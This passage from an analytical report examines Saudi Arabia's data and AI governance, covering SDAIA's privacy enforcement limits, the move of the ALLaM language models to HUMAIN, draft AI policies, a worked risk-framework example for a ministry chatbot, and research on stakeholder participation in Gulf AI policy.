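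It is doubtful that the committee could fine a public body. The English text allows fines on those with a "special natural or legal capacity", but "special" is probably a mistranslation of an Arabic word that also means "private". "Private" would fit the rest of the law, which distinguishes public bodies from private ones and leaves each public body to discipline staff who break the rules. If that reading is right, SDAIA can't fine a ministry.

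Without going through SDAIA, a user can sue for compensation, and the Public Prosecution can charge an official who deliberately leaks sensitive data for gain or to cause harm. Neither option works well for ordinary carelessness, because prosecutors would have to prove intent and a user would have to show that the leak caused damage, probably without access to SDAIA's internal records.

The law's exemptions for the state add to the problem. A public body does not need consent to process data for security or judicial purposes. It can also collect data from other sources, or reuse data it already has, when the "public interest" requires it, and the law does not define that term. Other organisations may give it personal data on the same grounds. A public body can refuse to let people see their own files for security reasons, and any controller must refuse if access would harm the kingdom's reputation.

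Article 16 of the personal data law forbids many disclosures that the law would otherwise allow, such as those that would endanger someone or break a professional duty. The ban applies even if the data subject has consented, but not if a public body requests the data for security or the public interest. A doctor's duty of confidentiality could therefore stop the Jeddah hospital from giving a file to an insurer, but Article 16 would not stop it from giving the same file to State Security, though other laws might.

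Privacy laws elsewhere, including in Europe, also have security exemptions. But European Union law requires data protection regulators to be fully independent, so that someone outside the government can check how the government uses those exemptions. SDAIA, by contrast, answers to the prime minister, who also chairs its board.

SDAIA has the technical staff and political backing to insist on getting documents from the Interior Ministry, which a small independent commission might struggle to obtain. This argument for the Saudi arrangement would be more convincing if SDAIA had published a decision against a state body. It seems not to name offenders, so outsiders can't tell whether any of the 48 decisions concerned a government agency or a state-owned company.

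SDAIA can also point to international recognition, having joined the Global Privacy Assembly, a forum of data protection authorities, in April 2026. Arab News' *Saudi AI authority to boost global data protection efforts* (2026) presented membership as a sign of progress in adopting best practices, and linked it to SDAIA's dual task of managing the national data portfolio and overseeing the privacy law. Critics object to this combination of roles. Membership gives SDAIA's staff regular contact with more independent regulators, which may influence them somewhat over time, but it does not change who investigates a leak from Tawakkalna. The critics' objection is therefore strong for data held by the state and fairly weak for data held by private companies.

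### New rules since late 2025

SDAIA adopted its rules on the secondary use of data on 25 December 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Saudi Data and AI Authority adopted General Rules for Secondary Use*. The rules allow organisations to reuse data for research, development, innovation or the public interest. For example, a university might want hospital admission records to study heatstroke.

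According to Okaz, the rules cover data requests between government agencies and between agencies and private organisations. An applicant needs a legitimate non-profit purpose and official approval, and can receive only the minimum data necessary. The data is then shared through the Data Market platform or another secure channel. Requests that serve the public interest get priority. If an agency refuses a request, the applicant can take the dispute to NDMO.

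The non-profit condition is an important safeguard, but it is hard to reconcile with the aim of helping entrepreneurs, whom Okaz lists among the intended users. A startup that wants hospital data to develop a product presumably has a commercial purpose. The condition's effect will depend largely on how NDMO handles the first disputes. The privacy law still applies to personal data, and it allows research without consent mainly when the data does not identify anyone.

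SDAIA has since proposed changes to two older sets of rules. On 6 October 2026 the newspaper Al Watan reported that SDAIA had opened a public consultation on the personal data law's regulations. The stated aim is to clarify procedures, including the provisions on storing personal data. Companies that use foreign cloud services will probably look at the storage provisions first.

A consultation on the data classification policy followed in November. SDAIA wants to clarify the procedures and the division of responsibilities, according to the business newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah. Classification determines what agencies can share or publish. If SDAIA kept the 2020 default of top secret for the political and security sectors, clearer procedures would do little to open up their data.

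## HUMAIN and the new AI rules, 2022 to 2026

SDAIA had a double role in AI, similar to its role as both regulator and operator of databases. It drew up the kingdom's AI ethics principles while its own AI centre was building the country's best-known language model and its president chaired a state-owned AI company. In May 2025 a new state company, HUMAIN, took over most of the work of building AI. SDAIA has since published or drafted several sets of AI rules, but none seems to be binding yet.

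### ALLaM and the Saudi Company for Artificial Intelligence

The Public Investment Fund (PIF), the Saudi sovereign wealth fund, formed the Saudi Company for Artificial Intelligence (SCAI) in June 2021. When SCAI began operating in early 2022, Abdullah Alghamdi was its chairman, according to SWF Institute's *SWF-Backed Saudi Company for Artificial Intelligence Starts Operations* (2022). PIF owned all of SCAI, so the company was never part of SDAIA, although Alghamdi led both. In Arab News' *PIF’s new AI company launches operations*, Alghamdi called SCAI PIF's arm in AI and said it would support the creation of "Saudi-owned solutions".

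In September 2022 SCAI announced that it would invest $776 million in a joint venture with the Chinese AI company SenseTime (Arab News, *Saudi PIF’s SCAI to invest $776m to boost AI in Kingdom*, 2022). It made the announcement at the Global AI Summit, SDAIA's conference.

SDAIA's AI centre, NCAI, was meanwhile developing ALLaM, a family of large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to answer questions and write. *UI-Level Evaluation of ALLaM 34B* describes the problem an Arabic model is meant to address, which is that models trained mainly on English often miss the nuances of Arabic language and culture. NCAI released ALLaM as a pilot chat app in May 2023, according to Middle East AI News' *HUMAIN Chat goes live powered by ALLaM 34B LLM*. A year later, IBM and SDAIA made it available on watsonx, IBM's AI platform for businesses, where clients could adapt it to their needs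 (IBM, 2024).

### What passed to HUMAIN

PIF launched HUMAIN on 12 May 2025. In its press release, PIF (2025) said the company would offer an Arabic language model, buy hardware and "streamline various data center initiatives", a phrase that does not identify whose initiatives. Later statements only partly clarify how HUMAIN and SDAIA divide their work.

| What | Before HUMAIN | Now | Evidence |
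|---|---|---|---|
| SCAI | PIF company with Alghamdi as chairman | Part of HUMAIN | Strong |
| ALLaM | NCAI | HUMAIN | Strong |
| ALLaM's developers | SDAIA | HUMAIN | Trade press only |
| Government cloud and data centres | National Information Center | Apparently unchanged | Indirect |
| Rules for data and AI | SDAIA | SDAIA | Strong |
| NCAI itself | SDAIA | Unclear | Very little |

In the first transfer, SCAI joined HUMAIN. SCAI (2025) announced this on its website, and Wamda's *PIF, Aramco join forces through HUMAIN to accelerate Saudi Arabia’s AI ambitions* (2025) confirms it. Alghamdi's chairmanship presumably ended then.

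On 25 August 2025, HUMAIN launched a chat app based on ALLaM 34B, which it called its flagship model and said built on earlier models from NCAI (HUMAIN, 2025). NCAI also developed a smaller model, *ALLaM-7B-Instruct-preview*, which is now under HUMAIN's account on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The model's page there still credits NCAI.

It is less clear who made the 34B model. *UI-Level Evaluation of ALLaM 34B* treats it as an SDAIA model that HUMAIN adopted, while Middle East AI News' *HUMAIN to launch a powerful new Arabic AI model suite* describes it as a new model developed from scratch. Both may be partly right. The second article also reports that SDAIA's model development team was one of the groups that merged to form HUMAIN, so much the same people could have started the work at SDAIA and finished it at HUMAIN. HUMAIN launched the app fifteen weeks after it was founded, which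 is a short time to collect the data, train a model of that size and refine it with more than 600 specialists, so some of the work probably began at SDAIA.

HUMAIN said the team behind ALLaM 34B had over 120 AI specialists, including 35 with doctorates, but did not say how many came from SDAIA. HUMAIN's headline called it the world's most advanced "Arabic-first" model, but the text below compared it only with models built in the Arab world. That comparison was based on a check by the Canadian AI company Cohere using a standard multiple-choice test.

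There is no good evidence that SDAIA gave up its government data centres. HUMAIN runs its chat app on its own infrastructure, and in October 2025, five months after HUMAIN's launch, Saudipedia still described the National Information Center as the operator of the government cloud. Most likely, HUMAIN builds data centres for commercial AI while SDAIA keeps the ones that hold state records.

Neither SDAIA nor HUMAIN seems to have explained what became of NCAI. In August 2025 Middle East AI News described it in the past tense, as a centre that "operated under" SDAIA. But the king created NCAI by royal order, and abolishing it would presumably take another. It may well still exist in law, though its main product and many of its developers are gone.

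HUMAIN has since moved further from the civil service. In October 2025 PIF and the state oil company Aramco signed a non-binding agreement to pool their AI assets in HUMAIN, in which Aramco would take a large minority stake. By September 2026 HUMAIN was planning to list its shares, seeking investors for a $2.5 billion fund to build more data centres, and preparing a venture fund of at least $10 billion, according to Fortune (2026). Its chief executive, Tareq Amin, said it would invest only in companies that agreed to use Saudi data centres or employ staff in the kingdom.

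The split removes the most obvious conflict of interest in SDAIA's AI work, since its president no longer seems to chair a company in the field he regulates. But SDAIA still isn't independent of HUMAIN. The crown prince chairs both SDAIA and the fund that owns HUMAIN, and SDAIA would have to enforce the personal data law against a company that employs former SDAIA developers. HUMAIN says its chat app complies fully with that law, and if SDAIA found otherwise, it would be ruling against one of the government's most prominent investments.

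### Which AI rules bind anyone

SDAIA's oldest AI rules are its ethics principles. SDAIA spokesman Saeed Alshahrani told Al-Eqtisadiah in September 2026 that work on them began in 2021 and that the kingdom issued them in 2022. Other accounts date them to 2023, perhaps because SDAIA released a first version in 2022 and a revised one the next year.

The official list of seven principles differs slightly from the one given by SDAIA's president, Alghamdi. Al-Eqtisadiah's report on the opening of a forum in Riyadh lists fairness, security, humanity, social and environmental benefit, reliability, transparency and accountability. The newspaper's account of Alghamdi's press briefing the same day leaves out reliability and transparency and includes respect for customs and beliefs. The principles are guidance and are not legally binding.

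The draft Responsible AI Policy, which SDAIA opened for comment from 3 April to 3 May 2026, would go further. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority opened consultation*, it would cover public bodies, companies, non-profits and individuals who develop, use or publish AI applications in the kingdom. Developers would have to design for privacy, transparency and safety from the start. They would also have to embed watermarks, Digital Policy Alert reports, presumably so that people can recognise AI-made content. Organisations would need internal governance arrangements for AI.

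SDAIA does not appear to have adopted the policy. Its entry in the OECD's database of AI policies, *Responsible AI Policy* (2026), is dated 8 September and classes it as binding but still "proposed or under development". According to the entry, supporting regulations and compliance mechanisms are expected to make the policy more enforceable later, so even after adoption it may be some time before anyone faces a penalty under it. The entry also lists early results, such as greater awareness of AI governance, even though the policy was not yet in force.

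At the end of June SDAIA published another draft, called "AI First", which would push public bodies to use more AI. According to the Saudi news site Akhbaar 24, it aims to raise productivity and improve services within a framework for responsible use. The draft fits with the Cabinet's decision to name 2026 the Year of Artificial Intelligence. By mid-September SDAIA's mass training programme had 1.2 million participants, according to Alghamdi, and SDAIA had launched a second programme for AI specialists in energy, health, industry, education and agriculture.

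The National AI Risk Management Framework is the most detailed of the AI rules, but sources date it differently. Gowling WLG gives April 2026. Arab News' *Kingdom launches framework for responsible AI adoption* (2026) reported the launch on 14 July, citing the state news agency. *Saudi Arabia strengthens AI governance with unified risk framework* (Elshaeri, 2026), in the same newspaper, presented the framework as new on 29 September. The September report was late, and the other two dates are consistent if SDAIA issued the document in April and promoted it publicly in July.

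The framework applies to every public and private organisation in the kingdom, but Akhbaar 24 describes it as a guidance document, and Gowling WLG calls it a governance tool that sets no performance benchmarks or rules for testing models. An earlier version may have been stricter. *Saudi Arabia ICT*, an undated note to American companies from the US International Trade Administration, described a draft with "compliance requirements" for developers. Although the final version is guidance, Gowling WLG expects it to influence later decisions on enforcement and liability. A company that ignored it and then leaked customers' data could face a fine under the personal data law, and would find it harder to argue that it had been careful.

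### A ministry's chat assistant under the risk framework

Middle East AI News' *Saudi Arabia launches national AI risk framework* lists four phases in the framework's risk management process. Gowling WLG lists five because it treats identifying risks and assessing them as separate steps.

In the first phase the ministry describes what the system is for, who may use it, what it must not do, which data goes in and out, and how much it does without a human. The ministry might decide that the assistant can explain the rules on unpaid wages but cannot tell a worker whether to sue. It also has to list the changes that would trigger a new risk check, such as a model update.

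Next, the ministry looks for risks in seven categories, including bias, privacy, misinformation, deliberate misuse and too much trust in the system. It rates each risk's likelihood and impact from 1 to 4, then multiplies the two ratings. A likelihood of 1 means less than a 1% chance in a year, 2 means 1–10%, 3 means 10–50%, and 4 means 50% or more. Scores of 1–2 are low, 3–6 medium, 8–12 high and 16 catastrophic. The ratings below are invented for the example.

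| Risk | Likelihood | Impact | Score | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It gives a wrong deadline for a wage complaint | 4 | 2 | 8 | High |
| It gives worse answers in some dialects | 3 | 2 | 6 | Medium |
| It leaks many citizens' case files | 2 | 4 | 8 | High |
| Users trick it into rude replies | 4 | 1 | 4 | Medium |

In the third phase the ministry decides what to do about each risk. It can avoid the leak by giving the assistant no access to case files, which might cut the likelihood to 1 and the score to 4. It can reduce wrong deadlines by making the assistant quote the published rules and pass unusual cases to a clerk. It could transfer some of the cost of failure to its supplier by contract, but it would still be responsible for the system. It might accept the rude replies. Every safeguard needs an owner, a timetable and a measure of success. The ministry then scores the remaining risks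 again and decides whether to approve the system, launch it with conditions, limit it or stop it.

The last phase continues as long as the assistant runs. The ministry tracks error rates and fairness against set warning levels, investigates incidents and updates its list of risks. If the wage rules changed, previously correct answers could become wrong, and a check before launch would not catch that.

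The process forces an agency to write down what it might otherwise leave vague, especially who is responsible for each safeguard. The scoring is cruder. Only a near-certain catastrophe reaches the top level, so a 40% yearly chance of a catastrophic leak scores 3 × 4 = 12, which is only "high". After treatment, the leak of case files in the example scores 4, the same as the rude replies, so an agency that ranked its work by score alone would wrongly give them equal priority.

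SDAIA's own worked example is a relatively easy case, an assistant that helps civil servants draft internal reports. It uses no sensitive information, and a person reviews everything it produces before use. SDAIA rates all eight of its risks as medium. The labour ministry's assistant would be a better test of the method, because nobody would review its answers before a citizen acted on them.

### The UNESCO centre and Alghamdi's views

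SDAIA has put a lot of effort into international work on AI ethics. Riyadh hosts the International Center for AI Research and Ethics (ICAIRE), which works under the sponsorship of UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture. The Cabinet approved the centre's statute in August 2026. Its acting director general, Majed Alshehri, is probably the same man as SDAIA's former spokesman, which would suggest that the centre remains close to the authority.

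From 14 to 17 September SDAIA hosted UNESCO's fourth global forum on AI ethics, after earlier ones in the Czech Republic, Slovenia and Thailand. Alghamdi said that about 60 ministers and heads of delegation took part in a closed session, and that 16,500 people registered, though the organisers had expected 1,200. These are the host's own numbers, but the attendance of so many ministers suggests that other governments take Riyadh seriously as a place to discuss AI ethics.

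At the briefing that opened the forum, Alghamdi said that rapid innovation could make AI riskier if clear governance and accountability did not keep up. His main worry was that people would hand important decisions to AI systems without enough oversight, particularly as the systems come to process more information than a human could at the same speed. He thought governance should develop alongside the technology, from design through to use, and preserve the human role, but he did not want to slow innovation. The next day, according to *‘Turn shared principles into action,’ Saudi AI chief tells UNESCO forum* (Hassan, 2026), he urged governments to work together and turn shared principles into action.

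One of his senior advisers, Abdulrahman Alhabib, said in Al-Eqtisadiah's *السعودية تطور أكثر من 12 أداة للحوكمة وتنظيم الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026) that humans are more dangerous than AI because they build it and decide how to use it. He added that Saudi Arabia had developed more than twelve tools for governing AI.

Most governments would agree with Alghamdi's position, which leaves open what should happen when safety and speed conflict. SDAIA has so far favoured speed, asking for comments on a policy to spread AI through the public sector before finishing a policy that would impose duties on developers.

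### Who has a say

*AI Governance in the GCC States* (Albous, Al-Jayyousi and Stephens, 2025) compares how the six Gulf states govern AI, using their national AI strategies, laws, policy statements and media reports up to January 2025. The researchers coded these documents for the problems governments wanted to solve, the policies they proposed, the political commitment behind them and the range of people involved. Agreement between the coders was 0.78 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

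They then rated each country high, moderate or low on four dimensions: policy vision, implementation and collaboration, stakeholder engagement, and ethics. They cautioned that the ratings show relative strengths and are not a full ranking. In their written assessment, they judged Saudi Arabia favorably but placed the United Arab Emirates slightly ahead. They credited the kingdom with a clear strategy, serious investment and a dedicated authority in SDAIA, and described both countries as emerging leaders in involving industry and universities.

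Albous and colleagues found that civil society groups and small startups have little influence on policy across the Gulf. They advised Saudi Arabia to look beyond high-level partnerships and involve more startups, researchers and civil society groups, and to strengthen accountability. They described the Gulf approach as "soft regulation", which relies more on strategies and ethical principles than on binding rules. SDAIA's AI rules still fit that description in late 2026.

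The study relies on documents, so it could miss informal influence, such as a startup founder who knows the right official. It treats a strong privacy law as a sign that a government is willing to work with outsiders, which is a stretch, since a government can write one without consulting anyone. The finding about civil society is more convincing than the ratings, because a government with broad participation would be expected to advertise it in its public strategies.

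SDAIA's consultations are the best evidence to the contrary. It invited the public, companies and non-profit groups to comment on the draft Responsible AI Policy through Istitlaa, the government's consultation website, according to Riyadh Daily's *SDAIA Invites Public, Entities to Share Views on Responsible AI Policy Draft*. It did the same with the "AI First" draft, the newspaper Sada reported. Small firms and charities therefore have a formal way to object to a draft. The risk framework also went through expert workshops and a study of users' needs. Most of these consultations came after the period Albous and colleagues studied.

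An invitation to comment gives people only limited influence, because SDAIA has already chosen the problem and the approach by the time it publishes a draft. A month is also little time for a startup without a legal department to respond. Large companies have more help. The US government's note on the risk framework urged American firms to comment and gave them an official to contact. The 2023 changes to the personal data law, which followed a consultation and mostly gave businesses more freedom, suggest that SDAIA listens to companies. There is no comparable case of a civil society group changing a draft. SDAIA does not seem to publish the comments it receives or explain which ones it accepted, and doing so for the Responsible AI Policy would be an easy way to answer the criticism.
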